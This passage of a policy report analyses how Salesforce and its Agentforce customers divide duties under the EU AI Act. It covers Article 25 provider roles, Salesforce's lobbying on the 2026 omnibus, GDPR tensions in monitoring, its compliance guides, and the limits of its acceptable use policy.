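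If Salesforce did exclude hiring, or sold the platform only for other purposes, the employer has changed what the system is for. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which reproduces that article as amended in July 2026, makes anyone who does this the provider of the resulting high-risk system. The employer can do this without writing code. Agentforce customers can instruct an agent in ordinary language, and a few sentences telling it to score CVs may be enough, because the test is the system's purpose. From December 2027 the employer would have to carry out the conformity assessment, register the tool and meet a provider's other duties. Salesforce would no longer be the provider of that system, but would remain the provider of the platform it sells to everyone else.

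Salesforce would have to help the employer comply. Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate closely, supply the necessary information and give the technical access that the new provider can reasonably expect. Where relevant, this includes three things:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system meets a provider's obligations
- information about known limitations and ways the system fails
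- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

Salesforce could still protect its trade secrets.

If Salesforce had clearly specified that customers must not turn the platform into a high-risk system, it would not owe the employer cooperation or documents under Article 25(2). The employer would still be the provider, with the same duties but much less help. Applicants benefit from such a ban only if Salesforce enforces it. If the employer ignores the ban, it becomes responsible for the tool's safety while knowing less than Salesforce about how the tool works.

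The employer's agent could also be seen as a new system made with Salesforce's tools, rather than a changed version of Salesforce's system. Article 25(4) would then require the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement what information, access and other help the provider needs. Schnurr points out that the article contains no exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk uses. Schnurr thinks they should be able to opt out, unless their marketing or other conduct shows that they knew of such a use and accepted it. If a salesperson helped the employer set up the ranking agent, Salesforce would find it hard to rely on a ban in the contract.

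The Act does not make clear which reading applies to a platform like Agentforce. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification, which could resolve this.

### What the customer does not know

Salesforce is right that the employer should answer for how it uses the agent. The employer decided to rank people, chose the criteria, supplied the CVs and had the recruiter read only the top 100. It would be unfair to hold Salesforce solely responsible for a use that it had forbidden and could not see.

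But the employer can't see everything either. It may not know whether the underlying model treats similar CVs differently, or whether a recent update changed the scores. It can test the finished agent, for example by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Schnurr accepts that a provider can in principle test performance independently, but adds that information from suppliers can reveal causes and vulnerabilities that such tests miss. A provider that reaches a model through another company's service also typically has no access to the logs kept there. Salesforce offers customers an audit trail of an agent's actions and outputs, which should help with Salesforce's part of the system.

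Companies were already complaining about these gaps before the omnibus. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Participants widely said that the Act left responsibility between providers and deployers unclear, particularly when someone fine-tuned a general-purpose model. The original makers tended to distance themselves from liability after a model was modified. An interviewee from Jungheinrich, a German forklift maker, described a "chicken-and-egg problem" in which the provider cannot supply all the information because it doesn't know what the customer will do with the system.

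The study includes too few interviews to show how common these problems are. The Jungheinrich interviewee's remark supports Salesforce's point about general tools, while the complaints about model makers support the customers.

Schnurr proposes passing information along existing contracts, so the employer would ask Salesforce and Salesforce would ask the model maker. This is more practical than expecting the employer to find and negotiate with every company whose software the agent uses, including some it may never have heard of. It would also make Salesforce responsible for collecting information from its suppliers, a much larger role than its 2024 paper gave distributors. Schnurr wants limits on what customers can request, since a supplier with many customers could receive too many vague questions. Such limits would suit large suppliers, and CERRE's project had support or input from Apple,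 Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, but the practical problem exists regardless of who raises it.

### The amendment Salesforce opposed

The original Article 25(2) already required cooperation, necessary information and "reasonably expected technical access", but it did not list what these included. In the 2026 negotiations on the AI omnibus, the European Parliament proposed listing documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and reasonable access for testing. It also wanted to extend the duty to the makers of general-purpose models built into high-risk systems. Hacker and colleagues had identified the omission of these makers as a serious gap, because a small company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model cannot use Article 25(2) to make the model's maker cooperate.

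Salesforce told negotiators to reject the amendment. It said it supported sharing information, but the new text would upset the balance already reached in Article 25 and in the code of practice for general-purpose models, particularly on "reasonable technical access". It also argued that the change would create legal uncertainty, undermine work on standards and defeat the omnibus's aim of simplification. Salesforce saw no need for more text because the Commission was already preparing guidance on Article 25.

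The objection about access is weak for companies like Salesforce that supply AI systems, since the law already required them to give reasonably expected access. It is stronger for model makers, whom the amendment would have brought under Article 25(2) for the first time. The argument about uncertainty is harder to accept, because with a list both sides know what to expect, and Commission guidance would not bind a supplier that refused to cooperate.

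Salesforce's interests were mixed. A stronger right to information could help it when it builds on another company's model, but when customers build on Agentforce, Salesforce has to provide the information. Its opposition is also hard to reconcile with its own principle that duties should follow information and control, because a customer that takes on a provider's duties needs the information to carry them out.

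The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes most of the list but softens it by adding "where relevant" and replacing "reasonable" access with "targeted" access. It leaves model makers out of Article 25(2) and instead names AI models in Article 25(4), so a model maker's help depends on a written agreement. A small employer may have little power to negotiate one with a large AI company, although the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models also require their makers to share some technical information. The Omnibus keeps the exception for providers that rule out high-risk use and specifies that it covers cooperation as well as documents. Salesforce therefore did not get the outcome it wanted on the list, but it can avoid the duty altogether by clearly excluding such uses.

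Salesforce defended the balance of the code of practice but, judging by the European Commission's list, has not signed it. The code is a voluntary way for makers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the Act. In September 2026, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed all of it, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and ServiceNow, which also sells business software. Model makers can show compliance in other ways, so Salesforce's absence from the list doesn't show that it is breaking the rules.

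### Monitoring and data protection

Providers also need information back from their customers. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, so that the provider can correct problems. If Salesforce is the provider of a recruitment tool, much of this data will be about its customers' job applicants.

In its October 2025 submission, Salesforce argued that this duty seems to conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The employer is normally the controller and Salesforce the processor, so Salesforce may use applicants' data only for the purposes its customer has set. Salesforce had also warned in the agents paper that making processors monitor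 or modify customers' data would let more companies access it and give attackers more ways in.

The tension is real but smaller than Salesforce suggested, because Article 72 allows deployers to provide the data, so a provider does not necessarily have to look inside a customer's systems. An employer could send Salesforce error rates and a summary of complaints without sending any CVs. The GDPR also lets a processor depart from its customer's instructions when EU law requires it to, but that exception is of limited use here because Article 72 does not specify which personal data, if any, a provider must process. Discrimination cases are harder, because someone has to examine data about individual applicants to find out whether a tool treats some groups worse.

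Salesforce proposed two alternative fixes. The first would require the provider only to give deployers the tools to do the monitoring themselves. The second would clarify that the provider must monitor only "system-level risks" and does not need access to the customer's environment.

Salesforce's second proposal is clearly better. Suppose 50 employers use the same ranking tool, each with 20 applicants who have taken a career break, and the tool scores these applicants slightly too low. An employer looking at 20 people might put the low scores down to chance, but the pattern would be much easier to see across all 1,000. The first proposal would not require any company to combine the results. Under the second, Salesforce could combine them using summary figures from its customers if they sent them, but the proposal did not require them to.

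Salesforce also asked the EU to align the Act's incident-reporting rules with those in the GDPR and other laws, so that companies do not have to report the same event several times. SAP made much the same complaint to Hacker and colleagues, which suggests that the problem is not limited to Salesforce.

The omnibus includes neither of the fixes for monitoring. Lawmakers kept the provider's duty but dropped the plan for a compulsory template so that providers could design monitoring to suit their organisation. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. It also plans joint guidelines with the European Data Protection Board on how the Act relates to data protection law. In either document, it could still confirm that providers may monitor their systems without entering a customer's environment,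 which is most of what Salesforce requested in its second proposal.

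## What Salesforce tells customers about compliance

Salesforce gives its customers non-binding advice on the Act through interviews, guides and training courses, and sets binding rules for them in its contracts.

Salesforce's main message is that it and its customers share responsibility for compliance. In *The latest on the EU AI Act with Matt Tonner* (2025), an interview of 22 October, Tonner, a senior director on the company's AI legal team, said that the platform needs "a very robust compliance program" and that customers "have a major role to play". Tonner explained that customers decide what their agents can and cannot do, and make very different choices.

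The idea is familiar from cloud computing, where the host typically secures its data centres and the customer secures its own accounts and data. It is harder to apply to an AI agent, because if an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the cause could be the model, Salesforce's platform or the customer's own instructions. Tonner did not say which duties belong to which side. The split also depends on whether the customer uses a language model that Salesforce supplies or connects its own. If the customer connects its own, Salesforce says in its *Agentforce Privacy FAQ* that it does not treat the model's maker as its subcontractor, and that the customer must comply with its contract with that maker.

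Customers have good reason to take their own compliance duties seriously. The European Commission has confirmed that the Act's rules for AI systems also apply to AI agents. Odaseva's *The EU AI Act and Salesforce* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching a deployer's duties, and at €35 million or 7% for a prohibited practice. Odaseva also wrote that many companies wrongly assume that using Agentforce is enough to comply. Odaseva sells data-protection tools to Salesforce customers, so it profits from their concern, but Salesforce's own documents support the basic point.

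### The guides

Salesforce's introduction for customers, *EU AI Act*, lists six steps toward compliance. The first is to put the company's data in order, for which Salesforce recommends its own product, Data Cloud. The second is to find out what powers each AI system and where it stands "on the risk scale", which leaves the hardest part, classifying the systems, to the customer. The other steps are to look for gaps, plan the paperwork, involve other departments and follow changes in the rules.

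Salesforce's *Deploying AI Responsibly* is a guide to the Act's prohibited practices. It has five recommendations:

- Compare the company's AI systems with the law, and keep a register of risks.
- Set up a governance body with members from several departments.
- Use Salesforce's built-in safeguards, and document which legal requirement each one helps with.
- Train staff, including through exercises on difficult cases.
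- Tell customers and employees how the company uses AI, and give customers a way to report problems.

This is sensible advice, though most of it would apply to any AI law. Salesforce was too reassuring about the prohibitions. It imagined a reader objecting that such practices are "pretty far from anything I or my employees would ever do", and agreed. But according to Odaseva, an employer that scores its customer service staff on the emotional tone of their conversations may be breaking the ban on inferring emotions at work. Odaseva has no figures on how common this is, but customer service is one of Salesforce's main markets.

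In a third guide, *AI Literacy and Compliance at Salesforce*, Salesforce (2025) told customers that the Act had set expectations for AI literacy for both providers and deployers since 2 February 2025. It pointed them to Trailhead, its free learning site, which had 400 modules on AI skills. AI literacy is probably the duty a supplier can help with most, since one course can serve thousands of companies, but a general course won't teach a recruiter how a particular ranking tool goes wrong.

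Much of the literacy guide describes how Salesforce governs its own AI. Its AI Council includes employment lawyers, who advise internal teams when a system could affect people's jobs. An employer that builds a hiring agent on Agentforce needs the same kind of advice but may not have anyone to give it, and Salesforce does not offer to provide it. All three guides carry a notice that they are not legal advice. This is standard, and fair, because Salesforce doesn't know how each customer uses its software.

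### The Einstein Trust Layer

The safeguard Salesforce mentions most often is the Einstein Trust Layer, a set of privacy and security controls built into its AI products. In the guide to prohibited practices, the company wrote that the layer's bias detection, audit trails and privacy features "help customers stay compliant".

In its report to the OECD, Salesforce said that customers get an audit trail of prompts, responses and user feedback, stored in their own Data Cloud account and under their control. This is useful because deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep a system's logs for at least six months. If a rejected job applicant complains, the record could also help the employer reconstruct what happened.

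However, someone would have to analyse the record to tell whether the ranking was fair. The layer's filter for toxic language also wouldn't catch an agent that used polite language but gave lower scores to everyone who had taken a career break.

Customers also need to check which safeguards work with which product. The *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (Salesforce, 2025) lists data masking, which hides personal details before text reaches a language model, among the safeguards for agents. According to a footnote, this masking "is disabled for agents", although customers can use it with some other features, such as automatically drafted service replies. A customer that read only the main text could easily assume that its agent masked applicants' names.

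### What the contract forbids

Salesforce introduced its AI Acceptable Use Policy in 2023. The version of 5 August 2025 closely follows the Act's original list of prohibited practices, including social scoring and scraping faces from the internet (Salesforce, 2025). Violating the policy is a material breach of the customer's main contract. Salesforce can change the policy by posting a new version, which takes effect immediately, so customers have to keep checking it.

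The policy and the Act overlap, but they cover different things:

| Use | Salesforce's policy | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring workers' emotions | Forbidden, except for medical or safety reasons | Prohibited, with the same exceptions |
| Ranking job applicants | Allowed, with conditions if the decision is automated and has significant effects | High-risk |
| Assessing people for loans | Automated decisions on payday loans forbidden, even with human review; no general ban on other lending | High-risk |
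| Giving someone individual financial advice | Forbidden unless a qualified person reviews the output | Not a listed high-risk use |
| Running a chatbot for shoppers | The customer must tell shoppers, unless a human is in the loop | The provider must design the chatbot so that shoppers are told |

The conditions on automated decisions apply to any decision with "legal or similarly significant effects". The customer must make sure a person makes the final decision and considers factors besides the AI's recommendation. The customer must also be open about the logic involved and give the people affected a right to an explanation, including the main reasons for the decision.

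Here Salesforce demands more of its customers than it proposed to lawmakers. Its amendment did not define "meaningful" review, but its contract already did in part, because a reviewer who simply accepts the AI's recommendation does not meet the contract's conditions.

In the earlier hiring example, the agent's scores alone eliminated 1,900 of the 2,000 applicants. If losing a chance at a job counts as a significant effect, the employer is arguably breaking its contract with Salesforce. The amendment would have been more convincing if it had included this test.

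But those applicants can't enforce a contract between two companies, and Salesforce may never find out about the breach, because the customer controls the audit trail. When the policy was new, Juliette Powell and Art Kleiner of New York University told CIO Dive that it might "look unenforceable", but violators could lose their Salesforce licences. That is a serious threat to a business that runs on the software, if Salesforce is willing to lose the customer.

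The policy does not forbid high-risk uses as a group, and it never mentions recruitment. Salesforce must help a customer that turns its platform into a high-risk system unless it has clearly ruled out such a change. The policy alone does not rule it out for hiring, although the terms for a particular product could. The policy is also unclear on credit. Customers may not use the software for "explicitly predicting" a person's financial status, which could cover much credit scoring, but the specific ban on payday lending suggests that Salesforce accepts other kinds of lending.

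Salesforce appears to have removed a limit on high-risk uses from its policy. In April 2025 it told the OECD that, under the policy, its generative tools were not intended for high-risk uses that could cause death, serious injury or catastrophic damage, including the operation of critical infrastructure. The August version of the policy has no such statement. Its notice on use reads, "Customer is responsible for determining if its use of these technologies is safe."

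That sentence may help Salesforce in a dispute with a customer, but it does not change the company's duties as a provider under the Act.

Salesforce still has its own disclosure duty even though its policy requires a retailer to tell shoppers about a chatbot. The retailer also takes a risk if it relies on the policy's exception for a human in the loop. A shopper is arguably dealing with an employee if the employee approves every message, but if the employee only glances at a dashboard, the shopper is talking to a machine and should know it.

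### What SAP tells its customers

A customer classifying its own use of a Salesforce product would benefit from knowing how Salesforce classifies the product. SAP's *EU AI Act Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (10 December 2025) promises SAP customers this kind of information. It says SAP is assessing each AI feature by its intended purpose, context of use and possible effect on fundamental rights. Features found to be high-risk are subject to controls throughout their life, including testing, human oversight and monitoring after sale. SAP also promises to register the relevant systems and share the required information about any high-risk designation, including the reasons for it.

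This was still a promise, as SAP had not finished the review. The FAQ does not name any high-risk features, and it says customers should not treat it as legal advice.

Salesforce's 2024 post on the EU AI Act also links to an FAQ about the law, which would be the natural place to assign roles and classify products. The FAQ does not appear in the list of AI resources that Salesforce (2026) updated in May, so it may have no contractual force. Salesforce does count model cards for its own models, help pages on testing and monitoring agents, and its ISO 42001 certification as part of its contractual documentation. The list contains no classification of products under the Act.

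Salesforce has a reasonable excuse for being less specific than SAP, because it cannot classify an agent that a customer has yet to design. But it also sells ready-made features, and according to its *Trust in the Era of Agents*, it reviewed more than 240 customer-facing AI capabilities before release in its 2026 financial year. It could tell customers which of those it considers high-risk when used as intended, and which modifications would change that classification.

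### One message for customers, another for lawmakers

In an interview, Tonner told customers that the Act "sends a clear signal on how the region intends to regulate" AI, and that this gave Salesforce confidence in its product plans. Eight days earlier, Salesforce had complained to the Commission that the Act's broad high-risk categories created legal uncertainty.

A company may know that the EU will regulate recruitment software strictly without knowing exactly which tools the rules will cover. Tonner acknowledged this, telling readers to expect guidelines on "a lot of the finer points" of the high-risk rules. In April 2026 Salesforce was still asking lawmakers for a framework that was "clear, predictable, and globally competitive".

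The difference over recruitment is more awkward. Tonner correctly gave the evaluation of job candidates as an example of a high-risk use, but did not mention that Salesforce had just asked the Commission to stop treating such tools as automatically high-risk when a person makes the final decision. A customer deciding how much to spend on compliance for a hiring tool would have wanted to know about that request. Tonner did say that the list was "likely to evolve", but attributed this to changing technology, not to lobbying by companies such as Salesforce. Still, Tonner was right to describe the law as it stood. Lawmakers did not change the recruitment category, and a customer that had counted on Salesforce's amendment would have lost time.

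Salesforce also changes its emphasis when it compares business and consumer AI. In its 2024 white paper, it told governments that consumer AI was more prone to misuse. In its February 2025 impact report, it wrote that "the stakes are significantly higher in the enterprise realm", because business AI can affect whole organisations, their employees and their customers. These claims are compatible, since misuse of business AI can be rarer but more damaging. But a risk-based law has to account for both the likelihood and the severity of harm, and the greater damage is a reason to regulate business AI more strictly.

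### Out-of-date pages

Some of Salesforce's pages still give the old timetable. In July 2026, the month the omnibus took effect, the Tonner interview gave August 2026 as the start of the high-risk rules. In November, Salesforce's (2024) post applauding the Act still said the law should be fully applicable by mid-2026. The high-risk rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027.

Both pages show their publication dates, and few companies update old news posts. But Salesforce presented the interview as practical guidance for businesses and could easily add a one-line correction. A customer relying on the old date would at least have prepared early.

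Missing a new rule would be worse, and the guide to prohibited practices covers the original eight bans but not the ninth, which the omnibus added, on intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The contract offers some protection because the use policy already forbids customers from using generative AI to create sexually explicit material, or any Salesforce AI service to create child sexual abuse material.
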